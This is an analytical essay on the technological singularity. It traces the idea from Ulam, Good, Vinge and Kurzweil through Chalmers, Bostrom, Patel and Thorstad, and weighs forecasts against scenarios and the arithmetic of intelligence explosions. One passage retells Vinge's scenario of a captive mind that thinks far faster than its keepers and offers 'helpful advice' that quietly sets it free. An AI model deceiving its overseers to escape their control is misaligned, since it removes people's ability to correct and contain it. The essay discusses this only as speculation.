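# The technological singularity: forecast, scenario or metaphor, and what its critics and advocates disagree about

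## What is the singularity, and what would make it a forecast, a scenario or a metaphor?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes so fast that human life changes fundamentally. In the usual account, a machine that can do the work of AI researchers helps build a better machine, which does the same work faster, and before long the technology is beyond its human makers' understanding. Writers disagree about how fast this would go, whether machines alone would drive it, whether people can know anything about what comes afterwards, and when, if ever, it would start.

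The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that this usually happens because the function goes to infinity. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. In the technological singularity, the function is the rate of progress.

### How the word got its meaning

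The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological progress is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam gave no date or odds for this and did not connect it to thinking machines.

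The idea of the thinking machine came from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

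Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the arrival of intelligence like that of Good's machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He knew Ulam's report and thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Besides AI, he thought it might come from computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or from biologists improving the brain. The AI theorist Eliezer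 Yudkowsky (2007) credits Vinge with coining the word, but it appeared in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann 35 years before the 1993 paper, so it is fairer to credit Vinge with giving it this meaning.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) made the idea part of a much larger theory of history, in which evolution and technology pass through six epochs and speed up as they go. He called this pattern the law of accelerating returns and set the date of the singularity at 2045. In his version, people merge with the machines they have built, whereas in Good's account the machines leave people far behind.

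### What would improve, and how fast

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The definition is loose, partly because there is no agreed way to measure non-human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Yudkowsky's proposal that intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources used. Optimisation power is the ability to steer the world, across many fields, towards what one prefers. By this measure, a system that achieves the same result as another with half the resources is more intelligent, whether or not it thinks like a person.

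Vinge cared more about the difference between speed and quality. He called a mind weakly superhuman if it was like ours but much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would also differ in quality. A dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand dog-years, he argued, might still not reach a single human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. People may still choose the goals and check the results, or they may have no part in the process, and writers cause much confusion by not saying which they mean. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the work into feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is delayed by the time it takes to train a new model, and the chip production loop by the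 much longer time it takes to build a factory. So "AI that improves itself" can mean programs that write better programs on existing chips, or an entire industry that designs and builds its own successor.

How fast such a process would run depends on the arithmetic of growth, which popular accounts often blur. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. Kurzweil likes to illustrate this with the Human Genome Project, which had finished 1% of its task after seven of its fifteen planned years. Critics took that for failure, but Kurzweil told Fortune that 1% doubling every year reaches the whole in seven more years (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, and then past 100). The last two years look like an explosion, even though the doubling time was one year throughout.

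Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the last: 1 year, then 0.9, then 0.81. Any number of doublings then fits into ten years. On paper, the quantity reaches infinity at the end of the tenth year, which mathematicians call a singularity. Shrinking doubling times do not always produce a singularity. If the second doubling takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, growth is still faster than any exponential, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no upper limit, so the quantity never reaches infinity.

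Real machines would hit physical limits either way. Kurzweil concedes that his singularity would not be infinite and would only look so from a limited point of view. Even so, some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity in finite time, while most other writers use it for any runaway rise in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI.

### Three meanings that people run together

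By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several ideas, and Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing them into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

He called Kurzweil's school accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next fifty years to bring only as much change as the last fifty will expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

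Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and predicting what a superhuman mind would do would likewise require being as intelligent as that mind.

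Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that makes smarter minds creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

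The core claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event horizon claim is right, nobody can say anything about 2099, and if the strong intelligence explosion claim is right, progress will have departed from the Moore's law trend long before then.

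Evidence for one meaning is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years for half a century. This is good evidence for accelerating change, but it is almost no evidence for an intelligence explosion, because human engineers did the work and the halving time never shrank. The price could fall in the same way even if no explosion ever came.

Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is more relevant, but it doesn't by itself show whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. If each improvement triggers 0.9 further ones on average, a first improvement leads to ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before the chain dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the chain keeps growing, and after fifty rounds a single improvement has become more than a hundred per round. Early on, the two cases would look much alike to the people in the laboratory.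 The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. A chain that grows by a tenth every round is exponential if each round takes the same time. Faster growth requires the rounds to get shorter, which is why Yudkowsky adds that progress would move from the timescale of human neurons to that of transistors.

The event horizon claim is independent of both. A superhuman mind could be opaque to us and still take many decades to arrive, so our inability to see past it is no evidence that it will come quickly. The claim also looks too strong if it means that we can predict nothing about such a mind. A weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves. Vinge himself expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at rates far higher than speech allows, and he discussed what would happen to the self when such minds could copy and merge parts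 of themselves.

### Four kinds of claim and how to test them

Even when we know what a writer means by "singularity", we may not know what kind of claim the writer is making. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" while describing it as part of "one crazy exponential", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. A company that bases its safety rules on such a statement, or a legislator who bases a law on it, should know whether it is a forecast, a scenario to prepare for or a metaphor.

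Some uses of the word "singularity" make no claim. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition of it as the time when technological development will be at its fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asks what follows from that definition. Nothing seems to, so critics have no premises or conclusion to test. The uses that make a claim fall into four kinds.

A forecast names an event, a date and a probability, so that people can score it later. One common method, the Brier score, counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. A single miss proves little, since events with a 30% chance happen often, but a long record is informative. Ulam kept an informal tally for von Neumann, who liked to predict political and military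 events. Ulam judged most of his guesses about the lead-up to the Second World War and its course "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and would come almost immediately, but it did not. The remark about an essential singularity cannot be added to that tally because it gives no date.

A scenario is a detailed and internally consistent account of one possible future. Its author need not think it probable, and the detail makes it less so. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about one in three. Pointing out that events took another path is therefore a weak objection. Stronger objections are that the steps are inconsistent, or that reading the scenario would not leave a planner better prepared.

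A metaphor cannot be refuted by the passing of a date, so it should be judged by what it helps people see and what it hides. "Explosion" makes it easy to picture a process that feeds on its own product. It also suggests a single place and instant, and can make people forget that a real explosion ends when its fuel runs out. "Singularity", often accompanied by a comparison to a black hole, conveys that old models stop working, but it also suggests that thinking about what lies beyond it is pointless.

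A conditional hypothesis has the form "if these conditions hold, an explosion follows". A critic can attack the step from the conditions to the conclusion, or can deny that the conditions hold. The passage of time alone cannot refute it. Muehlhauser separates the forecast that human-level AI will arrive before 2100 from the conditional claim that an explosion will follow if it arrives. He also reports a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which AI leads to an explosion if its makers produce it by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Such a condition is useful only if one can check it beforehand. If the only evidence that a method is extendible is that it goes on to produce ever more intelligent systems, the hypothesis is true by definition.

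### Three sentences put to the test

Near the end of his paper, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be "the last invention that man need make". The first claim is a forecast, and its form is quite good because it has a deadline, a probability above one half, and an event clear enough that nobody could claim it had happened by the end of 2000. But "more probable than not" could mean 51% or 90%, and the forecast's accuracy depends on which Good meant. At 51%, his Brier score (the squared error of a probability, where lower is better) is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. At 90% it is 0.81, which is much worse.

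The second half of the sentence, that people would *need* to invent nothing more, is a different kind of claim. It is the conclusion of Good's conditional hypothesis, and elsewhere in the paper he adds the further condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The end of the century neither weakened nor supported this claim. Good also begins the paper by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early, which is closer to a recommendation than to any of the four kinds. The abstract closes with a metaphor, the "deus ex machina" that man will probably construct in his own image.

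Vinge tried harder to make his prediction testable. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He didn't give a probability, though, and "surprised" doesn't supply one, since one person is surprised by an event with a 20% chance and another only by an event with a 2% chance.

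The event in Vinge's forecast is harder to define than its probability. The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge accepted several ways of getting there, including people working so closely with computers that the pair could reasonably be called superhuman. He also wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on probably any written intelligence test in existence. If that counts, the event happened before the forecast period began. A stricter reading requires strong superhumanity, which Vinge admitted he could not describe precisely. Anyone checking the forecast therefore has to choose a definition that he did not supply.

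Vinge makes the other kinds of claim in the rest of his paper. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" is a conditional, which he bases on competition. Each advance in automation brings such a great advantage that a government that bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. A critic can test this by looking at how rivals have treated other powerful technologies. The paper also sketches parts of scenarios. In one, a captive mind thinks a million times faster than its keepers and, over what it experiences as years, comes up with "helpful advice" that incidentally sets it free. In another, the singularity never comes. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and people would have very powerful machines that never woke up. This passage deserves more credit than it usually gets, because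 it tells readers what evidence would count against Vinge. He writes that he can offer only analogies for the weeks after the event, and he compares it to the rise of humankind.

The date is the most definite part of Kurzweil's prediction. He set the singularity at 2045 and described it as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He attached no probability, and it is hard to say how a judge would decide at the end of 2045 whether a transformation had been profound enough. His choice of date also depends on what counts as profound, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning by a research group that studies AI forecasts. He rules out the early 2030s because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be sufficiently profound, and chooses the mid-2040s because he expects the computing capacity that people produce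 in a single year to be a billion times more powerful by then than all human intelligence today.

Part of Kurzweil's prediction is a real forecast, because one can at least try to measure computing capacity. The claim that a given amount of computing will transform human capability is a judgement, and AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil elsewhere seems to agree that substantial progress in software is also needed. The predicted size of the event has also changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045, while the publisher's description of his later book gives the same year but a millionfold increase. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand but have the same date, which suggests that the date does not depend very closely on the size of the event.

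The table of contents of *The Singularity Is Near* shows a mixture of forecast, scenario and metaphor. Its section titles include "Setting a Date for the Singularity", "The 2010 Scenario", "The 2030 Scenario" and, later, "The Singularity as Transcendence". A reader could consistently accept the curve of computing power, doubt the date, find the scenarios useful for thinking about medicine and set aside the idea of transcendence.

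## Why do advocates expect self-improving AI to cause an explosion?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few sentences long, and later advocates have mostly tried to fill in what it leaves out. He claims that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than they can, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Only the first claim follows from how he defines the machine. The abstract of his paper gives just that claim, then turns to research on the brain.

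By definition, the machine designs better than people do, so if people built it, it can design something better than itself. That supports one round of improvement. A second round requires the new machine to be a better designer than the one that built it, which the definition doesn't guarantee. An explosion needs many such rounds. The machines must also use their ability, and the improvements must not shrink, or the rounds lengthen, so much that progress peters out.

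Even the first round of self-improvement is not certain, because Good compares his machine with "any man", but large teams build modern AI systems. A machine could outdo each engineer at a company and still do worse than all of them working together. Advocates usually answer that people could run many copies of the machine, and the copies would also be a team.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

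1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These periods are deliberately generous. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument and still think a singularity in the 2030s is very unlikely.

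A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might set technology back a long way, or people might decide a singularity would be bad and stop the research. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his argument would then show only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which is nearly trivial.

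Chalmers admits that resource shortages are hard to classify. For example, AI systems might be able to design a better successor but lack the chips to build it. If the shortage is a defeater, his conclusion still holds, because it only covers what would happen without defeaters. If the shortage means that the systems never had the capacity to build a successor, one of his premises is false. There is no explosion in either case, so the "absent defeaters" clause makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a prediction.

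Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers deny that an emulated brain would have a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

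The move from AI to AI+ depends on whether people produce AI by an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But Chalmers thinks emulated researchers running on fast computers could help find an extendible method.

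### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers fills the gap in Good's argument when he defends the move from AI+ to AI++. His crucial assumption, which he calls a proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this assumption, a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can design something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker could, and the same reasoning applies to each machine in turn.

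The argument needs this thesis because an explosion depends on how large the improvements are, as well as on whether they continue. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, a multiple that Chalmers suggests might count as superintelligence. In his example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this sequence still designs a better one, forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, so there is no explosion.

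The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis needn't hold for every possible system or forever, as long as people can build one type of system for which it holds for, say, a hundred generations. This more modest claim still requires sustained growth, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that advocates haven't supported it.

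Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared across people and machines, so Chalmers restates the argument without it. His version requires only some ability, G, where having more G makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with G. Programming ability might qualify. G would then explode, and so would any other ability closely enough correlated with it. Chalmers thinks such a correlation is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This version is easier to test, because programming ability is much easier to measure than general intelligence.

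### How fast it would go

The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes, so advocates often add an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985 for what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. If researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, then each doubling takes half as long as the last. In theory, the speed reaches infinity after four years.

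A machine that only got faster would not become more intelligent in Chalmers's sense, so either explosion could happen without the other. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) also separates the two, and compares what the machines and the people watching them might experience. In the example above, each doubling would still feel like two years of work to the machines, and only the people outside would see an explosion.

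The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more general way to think about speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, which differs from Yudkowsky's use of the term. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose a system has a capability of 100 in some arbitrary unit, its makers apply 100 units of effort, and its recalcitrance is 10. Its capability then rises by 100/10, or 10, a month. Either doubling the effort to 200 or halving the recalcitrance to 5 would raise this to 20 a month.

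Things get more interesting when the system itself supplies the effort. Let effort always equal capability, so that a system with a capability of 200 applies 200 units of effort. What happens next depends on how recalcitrance has changed in the meantime:

| Recalcitrance when capability reaches 200 | Gain per month | Gain as a percentage | Growth if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (halved) | 40 | 20% | Faster than exponential, reaching infinity on paper |
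| 10 (unchanged) | 20 | 10% | Exponential |
| 20 (doubled) | 10 | 5% | Linear |

AI improves itself in all three cases, but its growth rate increases only in the first. In one of Bostrom's models, according to Thorstad, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the first takes 7.5 months and the next nine take about 10.4 months in total. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take about twenty years.

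Bostrom's formula isn't evidence that self-improving AI will cause an explosion. We can measure recalcitrance only by dividing the effort by the improvement it produced, so the formula will fit any history. Advocates and critics disagree about how recalcitrance changes as AI improves, which economists try to estimate when they study returns to research.

### A strong and a weak hypothesis

AI might also improve very quickly for a year or two and then slow down. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, think the debate has paid too little attention to this possibility. They take the singularity hypothesis to be that a period of rapid technological progress will begin once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They distinguish a strong version from a weak one by how fast and how far that progress goes. They think the weak version is nearly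 as worrying for safety, the arguments for it are considerably stronger, and the objections to it are less compelling.

The weak version might be nearly as worrying. If AI research ran at ten times its current pace for one year and then returned to normal, progress would not become infinite, and the resulting systems might be nowhere near AI++. But the people who test AI systems, and the governments that regulate them, would have one year to deal with a decade's worth of changes. A safety test designed in January would be five years out of date by the summer. Safety depends on how quickly AI changes compared with how quickly people can respond, and even a short burst can be too fast for them. The strong version is still somewhat worse, because people have a chance to catch up after a burst ends, if nothing irreversible has happened by then.

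*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* comes to a similar conclusion. It rates the most extreme takeoffs as "highly improbable" but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly produce changes that matter for safety. The economics blogger who writes Noahpinion goes further and doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than today's rapid progress, or even distinguishable from it.

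Showing that AI won't become a thousand times more intelligent than people in eighteen months refutes the strong hypothesis but does little to refute the weak one. However, advocates who then defend only the weak one can't draw the strong one's conclusions, such as that people would have nothing left to invent.

### The argument in 2026

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. He thinks this would compress so much progress into a single year that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

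Patel's argument is about one ability, AI research, which plays the role of Chalmers's G. He doesn't start from AI that matches people in general, and in a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that today's systems are worse than people at almost everything. Chalmers had already noted that an explosion could in principle begin with a system well below human level overall, as long as it was good enough at making better systems.

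Patel's main evidence is the progress of AI models in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, by his account, one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He attributes this progress to mathematics having answers that can be checked. A model can attempt thousands of problems, find out which attempts succeeded and learn from them. He thinks results in AI research can be checked too, because researchers can run an experiment to see whether a new method trains a better model.

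But proving things is only part of mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want methods that work and would be delighted with a long list of small improvements that nobody fully understands. A long list of proved conjectures is of limited use to mathematicians, who want to understand things. Patel seems right about much of the work, but this doesn't show that small improvements would keep coming.

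Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that someone has to decide what to measure. She argues that much of the difficulty of AI research is turning a vague goal into a score that a system can't raise by cheating. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that real breakthroughs show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation and turned out to work for images too.

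These measures are not equally useful, though, because an automated researcher can check text prediction after a small experiment, while the general relativity test requires training an entire model on old books. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel notes that correct ideas can take decades or longer to confirm, and that Copernicus's model of the solar system at first made worse predictions than the one it replaced. If an important idea in AI looked worse than its rivals in early experiments, a system trained to raise its score would probably discard it.

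Wu's other worry is that someone has to produce the data AI systems learn from. Patel cites a study he commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (when a model learns from a large body of text) than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text. Patel argues that automated AI researchers could do both, in which case the finding would not support Wu.

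In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he then writes that AI already works at about ten times human speed and would also work nights and weekends, so each automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much in a week as a person. The arithmetic is about right, since a week has 168 hours, or 4.2 times a forty-hour working week, and ten times that is 42. But progress in AI may not rise in proportion to the work done. If an experiment takes a month to run, a researcher who thinks ten times faster still has to wait a month for the result.

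Companies could also run many copies of an automated researcher at once. A company that hires a thousand more human researchers soon runs out of brilliant ones, whereas the thousandth copy of a program is as good as the first. However, copies share the same blind spots, so while they might explore many different ideas, they might also all overlook the same one.

### What the argument leaves open

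None of these versions can establish an explosion by reasoning alone. They depend on several empirical premises:

- AI can do all of the work of AI research, including choosing what to study and how to measure success, and not only the parts with checkable answers.
- Each gain in research ability makes the next gain easier to get, or at least not so much harder that the process fades away.
- Faster and more numerous researchers produce faster progress even if the supply of chips, and the time that experiments take, don't improve to match.
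- Many copies of one system contribute roughly as much as the same number of different researchers.
- Getting better at AI research makes AI better at other things, including those for which there is little data and no quick way to check the result.
- The companies and governments involved let the process run.

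## What do philosophical critics find wrong with the argument?

The philosopher David Thorstad concedes more to advocates of the intelligence explosion than most critics do. Others deny that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, or that AI will get anywhere near human level soon. Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that the idea is coherent and that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that advocates expect after that.

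He attacks the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. Even respectable growth can fall far short of this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

Growth can also accelerate for a long time and then stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

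The example is a good warning against extending curves, but advocates don't have to believe in infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field does. He notes that a model can describe a process well for a while and fail later, and that a short period of very fast growth could still cover a huge range of capabilities. If AI became a thousand times better at research and then levelled off, there would still have been an explosion, even though the model wrongly predicted infinite growth. But Ord also helps the critics by showing that growth can head for infinity in finite time only if the time taken by each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. If every round takes, say, three months, even enormous improvements won't produce that kind of growth.

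Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting the growth that the hypothesis requires:

- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Resources are finite, and engineers eventually run into the laws of physics.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing resources behind it.

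Economists and engineers have most of the evidence on ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits. The questions of who bears the burden of proof and how resources relate to intelligence are more philosophical, because the answers depend on what counts as evidence and what "more intelligent" means.

### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that someone would consider it unlikely before looking at the evidence. He thinks advocates must do much more than show that an intelligence explosion is physically possible or point to a few considerations that suggest one.

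This principle is sound, but how much evidence it requires depends on how low the prior is. To reach 50%, someone who starts at 1% needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, while someone who starts at 20% needs evidence that is only four times as likely.

Thorstad doesn't give a number for the prior, and different historical records suggest different ones. Many technologies have improved quickly for a time and then slowed down, which suggests a low prior. But Ord reports the economist Michael Kremer's finding that the growth rates of population and the economy have risen substantially over the last million years, so acceleration has happened before. Neither record includes a period in which machines did the research, so it's hard to know how much weight to give either.

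Skeptics who predict that AI will keep improving at today's pace, even after companies can run large numbers of automated researchers, also have something to prove. They are claiming that those researchers would contribute little, which may be true but can't be assumed by default.

Thorstad also overstates his conclusion when he says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, because weak arguments for a claim don't make it false. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, Harris states the conclusion more cautiously, saying that we should consider the singularity unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges. Thorstad's arguments support this version much better.

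Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong hypothesis from a weak one, and the burden-of-proof objection applies mainly to the strong one. A thousandfold gain in intelligence within a couple of years deserves a low prior, because so many things have to go right for so long. The weak hypothesis, a short burst of faster progress, is much less extraordinary.

### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

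Thorstad argues that the intelligence of computers hasn't grown in proportion to their hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He thinks many readers will find this implausible, and that anyone who believes it should explain what it means.

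He also draws on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of five tasks that need a lot of computing: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly, so each doubling of computing power added roughly the same amount to the score. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing resources to grow faster than exponentially. He implies that hyperbolic growth, which mathematically reaches infinity in a finite time, would require even more.

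The transistor figures refute the idea that intelligence is proportional to hardware. They say little about self-improvement, though, because human engineers designed those chips.

The game results are harder to interpret because they depend on the scale. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists, as one argument against a singularity, that growth can look exponential on one measure and ordinary on another. The same point can weaken Thorstad's evidence. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

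This doesn't show that performance keeps pace with computing power. If a hundred times as much computing power adds 400 points, the program's odds improve only tenfold. But if computing power grows exponentially, so do the odds, and "linear" no longer describes the result.

Thorstad invites critics who dislike these measures to suggest plausible ones that grow exponentially, and says nobody has. The request is fair, but some measures can't keep growing exponentially. The percentage of problems solved, for example, can't go above 100 however capable the system becomes.

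Finding a better program is also different from giving a program more computing power. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero. The original AlphaGo learned from a vast collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero, which had a much simpler design, learned by playing against itself and became far better than any human in three days. One such jump doesn't show that a long series would follow, but automated researchers would presumably look for improvements of this sort.

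Suppose Thorstad is right about the scale, and a system gains one point on a test of research ability each time its software becomes twice as efficient. Suppose also that better systems find improvements faster, so that a system with 10 points doubles its efficiency once a year and a system with 20 points doubles it twice a year. The score then grows exponentially, by about 10% a year, even though each doubling still adds only one point. Ord uses an equation of this type to show that efficiency can grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite.

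So intelligence can grow exponentially even if it lags far behind resources, but the resources required soon become implausibly large. Going from 10 points to 20 takes ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Going from 10 to 100 takes ninety doublings, or a gain of about 10^27. It is hard to believe that software has that much room for improvement. Thorstad's objection is therefore a serious problem for the strong hypothesis, at least if research ability works like this. It is a much less serious problem for the weak one, because a few doublings in quick succession might be enough for a burst.

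### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. An explosion requires the thesis to hold through many rounds of improvement, including the later ones, when progress should be hardest. Critics can therefore accept that it held in Turing's day and still reject the argument.

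He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could replace "intelligence" with "design ability", but then his example would no longer support the argument. It isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could themselves design anything, and Turing's achievements suggest that he was much better at designing than an average person, not just slightly better.

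This is a convincing reply to the Turing example. It leaves the proportionality thesis unsupported, but it doesn't rule out that some type of AI system could satisfy the thesis.

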